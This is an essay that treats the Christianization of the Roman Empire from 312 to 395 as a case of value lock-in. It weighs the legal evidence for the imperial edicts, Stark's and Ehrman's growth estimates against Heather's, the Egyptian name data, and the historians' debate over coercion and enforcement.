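# The Christianization of the Roman Empire as a case of value lock-in

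## How the Roman state adopted Christianity, 312 to 395

The Christianization of the Roman Empire was the process by which its people, laws and institutions became Christian. In 303 the emperors were demolishing churches. By 395 their successors had made it a crime to sacrifice to the old gods and had taken churches away from Christians whose creed they rejected. It is a possible case of value lock-in because a few rulers may have fixed the values of a civilization in less than a century.

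Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values, or a narrow range of them, governs a society and stops changing for a very long time. A Roman case would be a Christian order that no later emperor, invader or reformer could undo. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses three more terms that help to analyze the claim. Contingency is how far an outcome depended on a few particular acts, without which it would have come much later or never. If the empire was going to turn Christian anyway, Constantine's conversion mattered less than it seems to. Persistence is how long an outcome lasts once it has come about. The emperor Julian's return to paganism lasted under two years, while Christian rule at Constantinople lasted more than eleven hundred. Significance is how much better or worse an outcome makes the world on average while it lasts. A ban on burning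 incense to a household god might therefore count for less than a change in how Romans treated their slaves.

### From persecution to patronage

The emperor Diocletian began the last great persecution of Christians on 23 February 303. His colleague Galerius, whom Christians blamed for the idea, called it off in 311, when he was dying. In an edict posted at Nicomedia, in what is now north-western Turkey, he still described Christianity as a folly and a desertion of ancestral custom, but he let Christians practise it and asked them to pray to their god for his safety and the state's. Christianity was therefore legal, at least on paper, before any emperor had converted to it.

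In October 312 Constantine, who ruled the far west of the empire, beat his rival Maxentius at the Milvian Bridge outside Rome and credited the Christian God with the victory. Historians dispute how sincere he was, though most now think he meant it. The answer matters little here, because his money and laws had the same effects whatever he believed.

Early in 313 Constantine met Licinius, who controlled the Balkans, at Milan. Licinius was a pagan, the Christian label for a follower of the empire's traditional cults. The two men agreed that Christians and everyone else could follow the religion they chose, in the hope that whatever was divine in heaven would favour the empire. They do not seem to have issued an "Edict of Milan" there, but a letter setting out their agreement survives. Licinius sent it some months later to governors in the eastern provinces, which he had just taken from a persecuting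 emperor, Maximinus. The letter explicitly extended toleration to the other cults and established no religion as the official one. It also ordered the return of confiscated church property free of charge, with the state compensating the current owners.

Constantine went further on his own, granting legal privileges to the Catholic Church and its clergy. The main evidence is the Theodosian Code, the collection of imperial laws since Constantine that Theodosius II issued in 438. In an October 313 letter, translated in UMass Lowell's *The Codex Theodosianus*, Constantine complained that heretics were getting Catholic clergy nominated as tax receivers, contrary to privileges he had already granted, and he ordered officials to find substitutes. In July 321 he let anyone leave property by will to the Catholic Church. That permission was probably worth more in the long run than any single gift,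 since an institution that can inherit and never dies tends to accumulate property. The Church's wealth was already substantial in Constantine's reign, according to the historian Errington (1997) in *Church and State in the First Years of Theodosius I*. It paid for church building and poor relief, and it let bishops compete for local influence with the emperor's officials.

Constantine reserved these privileges for "followers of the Catholic faith" and threatened heretics and schismatics with fines. He therefore needed to know who counted as Catholic, but in the 320s the bishops could not agree.

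### A creed that kept changing

Their quarrel had begun in Alexandria, where the bishop and a priest named Arius disagreed over whether the Son was fully divine and equal to the Father or ranked below him. Constantine summoned the bishops to Nicaea in 325 to settle it. They adopted a creed in which the Son is *homoousios*, "of one substance", with the Father. Christianity that holds to this doctrine is called Nicene. Nicenes called Christians who ranked the Son lower "Arians", often unfairly.

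Nicaea settled very little. Many churchmen disliked its key word, which does not occur in the Bible. Constantine drifted away from the Nicene party and was baptized on his deathbed, in 337, by a bishop with Arian sympathies. In 359 his son Constantius II pressed two parallel councils, at Ariminum in the West and Seleucia in the East, into accepting a vaguer formula, that the Son is "like" (*homoios*) the Father. In the East he then made new bishops accept the formula and deposed those who objected too loudly. Valens, who ruled the East from 364 to 378, continued this policy. Later Nicene writers portrayed both emperors as Arian persecutors. Errington thinks this portrayal is mostly victors' history, and that the two emperors were trying to hold one church together in support of one empire and would have taken almost any formula that achieved this.

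For about twenty years before Theodosius, the eastern emperors backed an official creed that he would class as heresy. Anyone who dates the lock-in to Nicaea has to explain this.

### The Edict of Thessalonica

Theodosius became eastern emperor in January 379, after the Goths had killed Valens at Adrianople. He was a westerner and a Nicene with few connections in the East, and he governed from Thessalonica for about eighteen months while the Gothic war went on. Fragments of 29 laws survive from that period, on subjects such as marriage, leases, treasure trove and the repair of public buildings, and Errington finds no trace of a church problem in them. But there was one in Constantinople, where the Nicene congregation was so small in 379 that it met in a private house. Demophilus, a popular bishop who shared Constantius's doctrine, controlled every official church in the city and the money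 and patronage that came with them.

On 27 February 380 (the 28th according to Errington), Theodosius issued the law that historians call the Edict of Thessalonica, or *Cunctos populos* after its opening words. He addressed it to the people of Constantinople and issued it in the names of all three reigning emperors, Gratian, Valentinian II and himself.

Theodosius began his edict of 380 by declaring it his "will", in the translation that UMass Lowell prints, that all the peoples under his rule should practise "that religion which the divine Peter the Apostle transmitted to the Romans". He defined this religion by its creed, belief in a single deity of Father, Son and Holy Spirit "under the concept of equal majesty", and by two living bishops who held it, Damasus of Rome and Peter of Alexandria. He commanded people who followed this rule to "embrace the name of Catholic Christians". The rest,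 whom he judged "demented and insane", were to bear "the infamy of heretical dogmas" and could not call their meeting places churches. They would be punished first by God and then by the emperor, but he named no penalty, such as a fine or exile, and set no deadline. The edict does not mention temples or sacrifices.

Textbooks usually say that Christianity became the state religion with this law of Theodosius. Oregon State University's *The Theodosian Code* puts it that way, and the headnote to Fordham University's *Banning of Other Religions* adds that other religions became illegal under Theodosius. The wording of the law gives this reading some support, since Theodosius addressed "all the peoples" and told them what to believe about the Trinity.

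Errington argues that historians have exaggerated the edict's importance. In his reading, the universal part expresses only a wish (*volumus*, "we wish"), while the order (*iubemus*, "we command") concerns only who may use the name Catholic and possess churches. He also argues that Roman laws of this period initially applied to a limited area, and this one went to a single city. Contemporaries hardly noticed it. The church historian Socrates, who drew on traditions from Constantinople and would have had every reason to celebrate such a law, did not know of it. His successor Sozomen did, but warned readers that Theodosius wrote harsh penalties into his laws and did not carry them out. On this view, the emperor was coming to Constantinople and used the edict to tell the city which kind of bishop he would recognize.

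Theodosius entered Constantinople on 24 November 380, sent for Demophilus and asked whether he would accept the creed of Nicaea. Demophilus refused, gave up the churches and gathered his flock outside the gates, where, as Errington observes, an edict addressed to the city did not apply. Theodosius then handed the cathedral to the Nicene leader, Gregory of Nazianzus, who took possession under military escort while most of the population protested. Even so, Gregory complained in verse that the emperor was too fond of persuasion. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Mark Hebblewhite's biography *Theodosius and the Limits of Empire* (2020), which covers the appointment, attributes it to Theodosius's wish to solidify his control over the church.

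Theodosius had named two bishops as the standard of true belief, and this test also worked rather badly. It gave one of them, Peter of Alexandria, a way to interfere in Constantinople. During 380 both Gregory and a rival, Maximus "the Cynic", obtained letters from Peter confirming their orthodoxy. Three Egyptian bishops secretly consecrated Maximus as bishop of Constantinople, in what looks like a bid by Peter to control the see.

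Errington seems to be right about the immediate purpose of the edict. The claim that it outlawed other religions is plainly wrong, because two later orders would make no sense if paganism had been illegal since 380. *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion AD, 364-395*, a dated list with summaries, includes an order of November 382 that a temple (probably at Edessa, on the eastern frontier) stay open for festivals and for people to admire its art, though without sacrifices. In June 386 the emperors were still telling local authorities to choose high priests for the temples from men who had not become Christians.

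Theodosius nonetheless imposed a creed, in stages. In 381 he convened a council at Constantinople that reaffirmed Nicaea, and on 30 July he ordered that all churches "immediately be surrendered" to bishops who confessed the equality of Father, Son and Holy Spirit. Dissenters were to lose their churches as "manifest heretics". This time he named a dozen bishops across the East as the standard, which suggests that he had learned from the Maximus affair. He sent the order to the governor of the province of Asia, and Hunt (2007), in *Imperial Law or Councils of the Church?*, notes that scholars disagree about its scope, as they do about the law of 380. Many read it as general policy following from the council, but Errington ties it to conditions in Asia.

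The result was not immediately secure, either. In January 386 Valentinian II, whose court was in Italy, restored the right of assembly to believers in the creed of 359. He described their doctrines as having been "decreed as those that would endure forever" under Constantius, though they had lasted about twenty years as official teaching in the East. The emperors rescinded his law in June 388.

The edict of 380 owes much of its fame to later lawyers. *The Theodosian Code in Its Christian Conceptual Frame* explains that Theodosius II's commissioners were instructed to collect formal edicts and laws designated "general". They included the edict of 380 in the Theodosian Code, though it was addressed to a single city, Constantinople. A century later, Justinian's compilers placed it first in his Code, under a title forbidding anyone to oppose the Catholic faith publicly. They kept the original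 address to the people of Constantinople, which also appears in Scott's (1932) translation, *The Enactments of Justinian*.

### The laws against sacrifice

Theodosius acted against the old gods separately and late. Historians dispute how much earlier emperors had done. Timothy Barnes holds that Constantine banned all sacrifice after conquering the East in 324, a view that Errington (1988) sets out and examines in *Constantine and the Pagans*. *Codex Theodosianus XVI.10.12 (8th November 392 CE)*, Roux's commentary on the most sweeping of the later laws, follows scholars who think that Constantine forbade only private and nocturnal sacrifices for telling the future, which pagan emperors had also disliked. Constantius II threatened death for sacrifice in 356 and ordered the temples closed, but the ban was temporary and probably had an effect only in Constantinople and some eastern cities. As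 late as 371, Valentinian I confirmed that official diviners could still read entrails.

In the early 380s Theodosius's restrictions on pagan practice still mainly targeted divination. On 24 February 391 the emperors wrote to the prefect of Rome, forbidding all sacrifice and closing the temples. Roux connects this change with Theodosius's humiliation by Ambrose, bishop of Milan. Theodosius had ordered a massacre at Thessalonica in 390, and Ambrose refused him communion until he had done months of penance, readmitting him at Christmas. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the penance caused the law.

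On 16 June 391, the emperors sent a second order to the authorities in Egypt. *There is a great new post over at the European Pagan Memory* (2014), a blog post, gives one English version, in which the emperors bar sacrifice and then declare that "nobody shall go around temples, nobody shall venerate sanctuaries". Judges who broke the rule faced fines, and so did their staff, unless the staff had opposed them.

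On 8 November 392 Theodosius wrote to Rufinus, his praetorian prefect (in effect chief minister) in the East, and this time he reached into people's houses. No one of any rank was to offer sacrifice to an image anywhere, or wine and incense to the household gods. He forbade ribbons on trees and altars of turf. Roux sets out the penalties:

- Anyone who dared "to immolate a victim for the purpose of sacrifice" or read its entrails was to answer as if for treason.
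- Anyone who burned incense to an image or decorated a sacred tree forfeited the house or land where it happened.
- The fine for sacrificing, in public or in private, was twenty-five pounds of gold, and accomplices owed the same.
- Governors and town councillors who failed to prosecute were liable to punishment themselves.

In 380 Theodosius had told the Christians of one city which of them had the right to the Christian name and the church buildings, and had added a vague threat. Now he was listing forbidden acts and setting fines for them, and his targets were pagans. He still allowed Judaism, confirming in September 393 that it was lawful and forbidding Christians to plunder synagogues.

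The law of 392 named no western emperor. Valentinian II had died in May, and Eugenius, a usurper whom Theodosius did not recognize, controlled the West. Theodosius defeated him in September 394 and ruled the whole empire until his own death in January 395. It then passed to his sons, Arcadius in the East and Honorius, who was still a child, in the West.

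## Would Christianity have won without Constantine?

Constantine was the first of the Christian emperors who ruled for all but two of the seventy years before Theodosius died in 395. If Christians were already on course to outnumber pagans in 312, Constantine only hastened a change that a later emperor would have had to accept, but if they were a tiny minority, the outcome depended on one general's convictions and the battles he happened to win.

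Bart Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity, used to think Constantine explained nearly all of the religion's success. He now writes that Christianity "may well have succeeded even if Constantine had not converted". Peter Heather, a historian at King's College London and the author of *Christendom*, gives the emperors far more credit, though neither historian thinks Christianity was bound to win.

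### Stark's arithmetic

The argument that Christianity could have grown without an emperor's support rests largely on a calculation by the sociologist Rodney Stark. Historians from Eusebius in the fourth century to Ramsay MacMullen in the twentieth had assumed that Christianity grew through mass conversions, because the number of converts seemed too large for slower growth to explain. Stark (1995) replied in *Reconstructing the Rise of Christianity* that nobody had checked this assumption with arithmetic.

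Stark supposed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade, or 3.4% a year. The Mormons had grown at about that rate for a century. After 26 decades, in the year 300, there would be 1,000 × 1.4²⁶ = 6,299,832 Christians, about a tenth of an empire of 60 million people. By 350 there would be 33.9 million, or 56.5% of the population, according to the table of Stark's results in Psephizo's *What will revival look like?*

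Stark treats Constantine's support for the church only as a consequence of Christianity's growth. In "Conversion and Christian Growth", the first chapter of his book, he writes that Christians had become so numerous that Constantine "found it expedient to embrace the church". If that is right, Constantine's absence would have changed little, because the next ambitious general would have faced a larger Christian population and had a stronger reason to court it.

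But the totals are extremely sensitive to the growth rate:

| Year | Christians at 30% a decade | Christians at 40% a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 67,000 | 218,000 |
| 300 | 0.9 million (1.5%) | 6.3 million (10.5%) |
| 350 | 3.4 million (5.7%) | 33.9 million (56.5%) |

A difference of ten percentage points in the growth rate changes the number of Christians sevenfold by 300 and tenfold by 350. Stark chose his 40% rate to match other scholars' estimates of 5 to 7 million Christians in 300, and did not derive it from ancient evidence. The Mormon figure reassured him that people can convert each other that fast. He showed that Christians could have reached 6 million by ordinary means, but he could not confirm that they did, because he had assumed that total at the outset.

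Ehrman, in *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, finds the match with Mormon growth a little too convenient and recalculates the rate. He starts with about 20 people who believed in the resurrection soon after Jesus's death and ends with 6 million Christians in 312, which requires growth of 56% a decade. Starting with 40 people lowers the rate to just under 53%. The result therefore depends little on the starting number and heavily on the total for about 300, which historians dispute.

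The ancient historian Keith Hopkins also used Stark's figures in his article "Christian Number and Its Implications". Ehrman writes in *Were Christians Statistically Insignificant in the First 200 Years?* that Hopkins checked them for plausibility and then accepted them for the sake of his article. The figures are too uncertain to support much more than that, since, as Stark himself concedes, nobody will ever find a lost Roman census of religion.

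Growth also had to slow down, because at a steady 40% a decade there would have been more Christians than inhabitants of the empire by about 367. The simplest way to allow for this is a logistic curve, in which the ratio of Christians to everyone else grows by a fixed percentage. If that ratio grows by 40% a decade, Christians become half the population in about 367, and Constantine hardly matters. At 30%, they reach half in about 459 and are still only a sixth of the empire in 400, so without Constantine, Theodosius's sons would have inherited an overwhelmingly pagan empire.

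Ehrman accepts that Christianity's growth slowed. Big Think's summary of his figures dates the slowdown to around 300 and says Christians could still have dominated the empire by 400, with or without Constantine.

### Friends, nurses and wives

Stark also had a theory of why the percentage might hold steady for so long. A religion that spreads through friendships gains a new circle of acquaintances with every convert, so the more converts it has, the more people it can reach. Early in his career, Stark had followed the first American missionaries of the Unification Church, the "Moonies". According to *Book Review: The Rise Of Christianity*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the first convert was a missionary's landlady, the next two were the landlady's friends, and the group had never attracted a stranger when Stark arrived.

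Stark thought that several features of Christian life kept this going in antiquity. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), Christians looked after each other in epidemics and so survived in greater numbers than pagans. They also forbade infanticide, which pagans practised mainly on girls. Stark cites an estimate of 131 men for every 100 women in the city of Rome. He calculates that a group that starts with equal numbers of men and women, grows by 30% a decade through conversion alone and attracts two women for every man will be 62% female after fifty years. If Christians had a surplus of women, many Christian women would have married pagans, and some of the husbands would have followed their wives into the church.

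Parts of Stark's argument are shaky. One of his main pieces of evidence for a surplus of women among Christians is a list of clothes taken from a church at Cirta in North Africa in 303, which included 82 women's tunics and 16 men's. The church had collected the clothes for the poor, so they are weak evidence of who attended. The Astral Codex Ten review cites the historian Michele Salzman, who studied some 400 aristocrats of the fourth century and found few mixed marriages and no surplus of women among the converts. The reviewer also points out that the Roman population held steady or grew slowly for centuries, so pagans as a whole can't have had as few children as Stark's account suggests. Ehrman recalls in *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow?* that specialists in early Christianity disliked Stark's book for its uncritical use of ancient sources, though he considers the calculations its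 most significant part.

These objections weaken Stark's explanation of the growth more than they do the idea that such growth was possible. The pace was modest, whatever caused it. Ehrman, quoted in Newsday, puts it at two or sometimes three converts a year for every hundred Christians.

Pagan cults may also have been weakening. In an extract on the PBS website, Stark argues that they were fragile because they depended on money from the state and a few rich donors. He cites the papyrologist Roger Bagnall, who found that imperial support for building and decorating Egyptian temples declined markedly after Augustus, some three centuries before Constantine.

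### Christian names in Egypt

Testing Stark's curve requires evidence that he did not use to build it. The best comes from Egypt, where contracts, tax lists and receipts survive on papyrus. In 1982 Bagnall counted the people with recognizably Christian names in a selection of these documents. Many Christians had ordinary names, so scholars scale up the raw share. One graph in Dosoo's *Magical Names* multiplies it by 1.5.

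Evangelical Textual Criticism's *Christianization of Egypt* (2009) lists Bagnall's percentages of Christians in Egypt as 2.4% in 274, 13.5% in 275, 10.5% in 278, 18% in both 310 and 313, 50% in 318 and 78% in 353. The upward trend is clear, but the individual figures are erratic. They imply that the Christian share rose more than fivefold between 274 and 275, which is impossible, and a rise from 18% to 50% between 313 and 318 is not much easier to believe.

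Stark had not seen these figures when he proposed his rate. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, fitted a levelling-off curve to them and found that it nearly matched Stark's. He then added data from a German scholar's list of pagan and Christian office-holders between 324 and 455, which fell along the same curve. Turchin regards this as a successful prediction.

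The graph has little bearing on whether Constantine mattered. Christian emperors appointed nearly all of those officials, and imperial favour would produce the same rise in the Christian share. Turchin also mentions that conversion to Islam in Iran and Spain, both under Muslim rulers, followed the same kind of curve at a similar speed. If people convert along the same curve with or without government support, a good fit after 312 cannot distinguish steady growth from the effect of imperial favour.

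The early dates are more useful, and the early period lasted longer in Egypt than in Rome. Constantine's patronage did not reach Egypt until twelve years after the Milvian Bridge, because the persecutor Maximinus ruled there until 313 and the pagan Licinius until 324. Bagnall's figure for 318 would mean that half of Egypt was already Christian by then, but he revised his estimate of the pace of growth in 1987 after one of the documents was redated.

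Depauw and Clarysse (2013), in *How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt?*, repeated the exercise with every personal name in the fourth-century documents, on papyrus and on potsherds. They estimate that Christians were 20 to 30% of the population around 313 and a majority around 350, which is close to Bagnall's revised curve. (Dosoo reports their date for the majority as the mid-fifth century, but their abstract has 350.) This is probably the best evidence for Stark's side, since at least a fifth of Egyptians seem to have become Christians before Constantine ruled them.

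The pattern of growth after 313 is less clear. To get from 20 or 30% of the population in 313 to half in 350, the ratio of Christians to non-Christians had to grow by an average of between 26% and 45% a decade. Stark's 40% is within that range, but growth could also have been slower at first and then jumped under Constantine's sons.

Other scholars doubt that names can support such strong conclusions. Ewa Wipszycka questioned their value in 1986, and Bagnall replied to her in *Conversion and Onomastics* (1987). After the recount, Frankfurter published *Onomastic Statistics and the Christianization of Egypt* (2014). According to Dosoo, he objects that "conversion" has no fixed meaning, since it is unclear how much someone had to believe or take part to count as a Christian, and a name may not measure either. Parents also usually choose names, so the name of an adult who signed a contract in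 350 may reflect what the family believed in 320.

### The case for the emperor

Heather thinks Stark's starting total is far too high. In The Ancients' *Rise of Christianity* (2026), a podcast interview, he bases his own estimate on where people lived. About nine in ten Romans were peasants, and Christianity did not reach the countryside systematically until the sixth century, although it had made some headway in rural Egypt, Syria, Asia Minor and North Africa. In 300, about 600 of the empire's 1,800 or so cities had an organized Christian community with a bishop. City-dwellers were 10 to 15% of the population, so even if everyone in those 600 cities had been Christian, Christians would have made up at most 5% of the empire. But not everyone in them was Christian. Even at Antioch, the oldest continuous Christian community, Christians were only about a third of the inhabitants as late as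 the 380s. Heather estimates that 1 to 2% of the empire was Christian.

Stark's own model reaches that figure if growth is 30% a decade. The figure for Antioch also fits poorly with his curve, which has most of the empire Christian by 350. A generation later, after decades of imperial favour, a city where Christianity had every advantage was still two-thirds Jewish and pagan.

But Heather's total is hard to reconcile with the Egyptian names. His 1 to 2% of 60 million is 0.6 to 1.2 million people. If Egypt had only four million inhabitants, the lower estimate by Depauw and Clarysse would put 800,000 Christians there alone, which leaves very few for Syria, Asia Minor, North Africa and Rome. A total between Heather's and Stark's seems more likely than either.

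Even if Christians had made up a tenth of the population, they would not have forced an emperor to join them. The historians Norman Baynes and Paul Veyne, who also considered Constantine decisive, stressed how few Christians there were in 312 and how little pressure a ruler faced to join them. J.B. Bury went further, calling Constantine's revolution "perhaps the most audacious act ever committed by an autocrat" in defiance of most of his subjects. Peter Brown quotes the passage in his review of *Christendom* for The New York Review of Books.

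Constantine behaved as though he had more to lose than to gain by openly professing Christianity. Heather divides his public religion into four stages. He began as a conventional pagan, then promoted a single god associated with the sun. After the Milvian Bridge he presented himself as a Christian to Christians and as a vague monotheist to everyone else. Only after defeating Licinius in 324 did he present himself as a Christian to all his subjects. Each change followed a victory. Romans believed that heaven chose their emperors and showed its choice on the battlefield, so each victory left him freer to say what he thought. (Heather suspects he had been a Christian all along and had hidden it during the persecution.) By the same logic, if Maxentius had won in 312, Romans would have credited his gods.

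Heather gives even more weight to Constantine's successors. One Christian emperor might have been an oddity, but a century of them, interrupted only by Julian's short reign, changed what an ambitious Roman had to profess. Heather admits he does not know whether Julian could have started a line of pagan emperors if he had returned victorious from Persia.

Brown accepts much of this but thinks Heather makes ordinary believers too passive. His best counterexample is Patrick, who escaped from slavery in Ireland. Patrick went back in the fifth century to preach there, beyond the reach of any emperor, because he believed the Holy Spirit had told him to. Heather gives a partial answer in another interview, Club Troppo's *Elite Capture* (2023). He says medieval monks copied the texts that survive, and they preferred stories of people who converted out of conviction. Such people existed, he says,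 but the sources make them look more typical than they were.

### Which Christianity won

Stark's model has no bearing on which form of Christianity would prevail, and chance played a larger part in that outcome. In early 378 the Nicenes looked like the losing side in the East. By Heather's count, a creed that ranked the Son below the Father was official for 35 of the 56 years between Nicaea and the council of 381. Scripture could not settle the dispute, because each side had texts that the other had to explain away. In Matthew, Mark and Luke, Christ suffers and submits to the Father's will, while John opens by declaring that the Word was God.

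Valens's death at Adrianople later that year let Gratian, the emperor in the West, give the eastern throne to Theodosius. If Valens had survived the battle, even in defeat, Theodosius would have had no eastern churches to hand over to the Nicenes. It was luck that a western court got to choose the eastern emperor, but once it did, it was likely to choose a Nicene.

The result was still not safe after Theodosius. The Goths and Vandals had learned the creed of Constantius and Valens, and in the fifth century they took over much of the West. By 484 a fifth of the Nicene bishops in Vandal Africa had gone over to the Vandal church, according to a document from Laon Cathedral that Brown describes. Heather thinks the barbarian kings came "within a whisker" of making their creed permanent. That seems too strong, since four in five bishops had held out, but the defections do suggest that the winning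 creed still depended on who ruled.

### What would settle the dispute

Ehrman and Heather disagree most sharply about the number of Christians around 300, and the effect of Constantine's conversion depends on it. Ehrman counts 6 million in 312 and about 30 million by 400. That is growth of about 20% a decade, well below what he needs for the earlier period, so the conversion leaves no visible mark. If there were only 0.9 million in 300, as Heather's estimate implies, reaching the same 30 million takes 42% a decade, up from about 30% before. Growth then speeds up just as the emperors become Christian. (Heather would presumably reject the 30 million as well, given what he thinks of the countryside.)

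Ehrman and Heather also mean different things by winning. Ehrman asks whether Christianity could have become the religion of the multitudes. Heather mostly tries to explain how nearly everyone in Europe came to follow a single set of religious rules, and he told Club Troppo that he knows of no comparable uniformity that arose without the use of power at almost every level. Both could be right. Without Constantine, Christianity might have succeeded in becoming the empire's largest religion but still had to coexist with the others, which would not be lock-in.

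Historians might still find better evidence of how many people were Christian. A series of dated names from another province before 312 would show whether Egypt was exceptional. In Egypt, documents that give people's ages would let historians compare children born under Licinius with those born after 324, and a sudden rise in Christian names among the younger group would suggest that Constantine's rule had an effect. The Christians of Mesopotamia are the closest to a control group, since they lived under Persian kings who never converted. If their numbers grew at close to the Roman rate through the fourth century, Constantine would look much less important.

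## How far imperial power fixed Christian belief and conduct

The Christian emperors gave the Church money and legal privileges, and placed more and more bans on its rivals. Historians disagree about how much this achieved. In *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, Edward Gibbon described the ruin of paganism under Theodosius as perhaps the only complete destruction of an old and popular religion. Two centuries later, Ramsay MacMullen's *Christianizing the Roman Empire* (1984) also attributed conversions after Constantine in large part to money and force.

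The best-known dissenter is Peter Brown. Brown (1993), in *Aspects of the Christianisation of the Roman World*, accepts that the emperors were intolerant but thinks that historians who rely on their laws overstate the coercion. The government depended on town councillors and landowners to collect its taxes, and could not afford to antagonize them every year over religion as well. A biographer of Porphyry, bishop of Gaza, has the emperor Arcadius refuse in about 400 to destroy the city's temples, because its pagans paid promptly and might run away. Brown allows that the story may be invented, but its author evidently expected readers to believe it of an emperor. (In the same biography the empress soon gets Porphyry his order, and the main temple burns.)

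Both accounts fit some of the evidence, because the emperors used very different means and did not enforce them equally well.

### Privileges, property and careers

Privileges were the easiest to enforce because a priest with an exemption from taxes or town duties had every reason to claim it. In March 395 Arcadius and Honorius confirmed all earlier laws in the clergy's favour, according to *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion, AD 395-431*. Emperors also set limits. Clergy who traded had to pay the tradesmen's tax, and in 370 Valentinian I stopped churchmen from taking legacies from the widows they visited, evidently because they had been receiving them. He extended that rule to bishops two years later, as *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion AD, 364-395* records.

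Property also changed hands quickly. Julian gave the temples estates from the imperial domain, and Valentinian and Valens took them back in 364, the year after his death. Watson (2013) describes both of their orders in *Black-Robed Fury*. These orders were probably among the best-enforced religious laws of the century, since the emperors gained from them. The church's accumulation of wealth was harder to reverse. Kate Cooper, who contributed to *How Did Christianity Change the Roman Empire?* with Peter Sarris, notes that a few monasteries still survive, including St Catherine's on Mount Sinai, founded in Justinian's reign.

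Emperors used official careers to promote Christianity more by favouring Christians than by excluding others. Symmachus, a prominent pagan, was prefect of Rome in 384. Theodosius I gave high honorary rank to the pagan orator Libanius and to Gamaliel, the Jewish patriarch in Palestine. Theodosius II barred pagans from imperial service only in 415 or 416, and even after that the historian Zosimus, an outspoken pagan, held the rank of count several generations later.

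### Heretics

The emperors worried more about Christian dissenters than about pagans. Watson counts 66 laws on heretics in the Theodosian Code and 25 on pagans, sacrifices and temples. The usual penalties were the loss of churches, of the right to assemble and sometimes of the right to make a will. Enforcement depended on politics. In 395 the emperors restored the right of the Eunomians, a radical Arian group, to make wills. In 432 or 433 the prefect Taurus reportedly talked Theodosius II out of forcing a doctrinal formula on the bishops of Cilicia, in southern Asia Minor, by swearing that this would ruin the region's cities and stop them paying tax.

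North Africa is an example of how enforcement worked in practice. Its Donatist Christians had split from the Catholics over clergy who gave way during the great persecution. In January 412 Honorius ordered landowners to flog Donatist tenants who would not conform. Brown pairs this law with a letter in which a small-town notable congratulates a Catholic bishop on winning over an estate's Donatist peasants without threats. Brown finds the letter "studiously disingenuous", but he thinks the bishop did have to be careful. Tenants near Hippo who disliked their Catholic bishop threatened to leave unless their landowner got them into another diocese.

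Brown argues persuasively that flogging was not routine. But the peasants in the letter did become Catholics, under a landlord who could have had them beaten, and Brown himself writes of "ceremonious bullying". He and MacMullen disagree about how often officials used force, but much less about whether ordinary people were free to refuse.

### Sacrifice and the temples

In August 395, seven months after Theodosius died, his sons repeated the ban on sacrifice and threatened governors who failed to enforce it. The repetition shows that some people were still sacrificing, but not how many. The legal historian Jill Harries, whose work Watson follows, warns against inferring from this that nobody obeyed. Emperors often reissued a law because an official had asked for one, and a recent decree was easier to enforce than an old one.

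Libanius, a teacher of rhetoric at Antioch who had admired Julian and never converted, wrote a speech in about 386 asking Theodosius to protect the temples of Syria. He complained that monks were attacking them with wood, stones and iron, stripping the roofs and overturning the altars, and then seizing peasants' land on the pretext that it was sacred.

Libanius's argument was mainly legal. Theodosius had banned sacrifice but had not closed the temples or forbidden incense. The monks said they were punishing people who sacrificed, and Libanius replied that no witness had ever come forward. In the English version on Project Gutenberg, he admits that villagers had killed and eaten oxen at festivals, but says they used no altar to catch the blood, burned no portion and poured no libation. He also argues that people who trembled at a tax collector's cloak would not defy the emperor.

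An advocate would say this whether or not it was true, so the speech is poor evidence that sacrifice had stopped, though it is better evidence of what was safe to admit. By the 380s even a defender of the temples treated blood sacrifice as indefensible, while the holiday, the feast and the hymns carried on. Bishops found the festivals much harder to suppress than sacrifice. At Carthage in 404, Augustine preached for two and a quarter hours against the New Year celebrations going on outside. First Things' *What is "Christianization"?* notes that the Catholic princes at Ravenna were still taking part in them forty years later.

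Libanius also denied that force produced belief. He wrote that frightened pagans went to church but prayed there to nobody or to the old gods, like an actor playing a king. He argued that in religion people "ought to be persuaded, not compelled". He may well have been right about those converts, but their children grew up going to church and had never seen a public sacrifice, so compulsion by law could still make believers of them.

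Historians disagree about how much temple destruction Christians carried out. Edward Watts, in *Fiddling while Rome converts*, largely accepts Libanius's speech and describes a "march of terror" led by the prefect Cynegius, which Theodosius must have approved. Watson checks the speech against archaeology and concludes that Libanius exaggerated. He cites an empire-wide survey by Richard Bayliss, who found about 120 temples that Christians had turned into churches and 43 that may have been destroyed, only four of which had archaeological proof of destruction. Christians mostly turned temples into churches after 450, often when the buildings had stood empty for years. In Gaul, where St Martin was famous for demolishing shrines, at most seven temples are candidates for deliberate destruction.

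Four is a minimum, since excavators can seldom tell whether a temple was destroyed by a mob, an earthquake or builders taking its stone. Christians could also end worship by smashing an altar or knocking the face off a statue, which left the walls intact. Brown accepts that attacks of this kind were widespread under Theodosius. He suspects that a Christian prefect on an official tour was more effective than the monks, and that Libanius concentrated on the monks because they had no legal standing and were safe to insult. The attackers were not always the stronger side. At Sufes in North Africa, pagans killed sixty Christians after someone overturned a statue of Hercules, and the town council then demanded that the Christians pay to regild the statue's beard.

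On 31 January 438, half a century after Libanius wrote, Theodosius II complained that "a thousand terrors of the laws" and the threat of exile still did not stop pagans from sacrificing. He now threatened their property and their lives. *The signs of ruin in the Theodosian Code and Novels* (Pearse 2009) quotes his reasoning, in which he asks why spring has lost its charm and why the harvests have failed, and blames the pagans. He had little reason to advertise the failure of his own laws if there were no pagans left to defy them, though he may have exaggerated their number because he was looking for someone to blame for the bad weather.

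The regional studies that Watson summarizes suggest a rough timetable in which public cult ended in most provinces during the fourth century and private worship lasted in places into the sixth. In that century, by Sarris's account, Justinian made it illegal to be a pagan at all. Emperors could stop public rites within a generation or two, but they took about two centuries to extend that control to worship at home.

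### Julian's reversal

Julian, Constantine's nephew, had a Christian upbringing and became sole emperor in November 361. He restored sacrifice, reopened temples and returned their property. He withdrew the clergy's privileges and barred Christians from teaching the classics, but did not order a general persecution. Instead he appointed men such as Alexander of Baalbek, a bad-tempered pagan whom he made governor of Syria partly to harass Christians. Libanius, himself a pagan, wrote to Alexander on behalf of a Christian town councillor, advising him that gentleness would achieve his aim. This is good evidence for Brown's view, because the need to keep the support of local notables restrained a pagan emperor's officials as it did a Christian emperor's.

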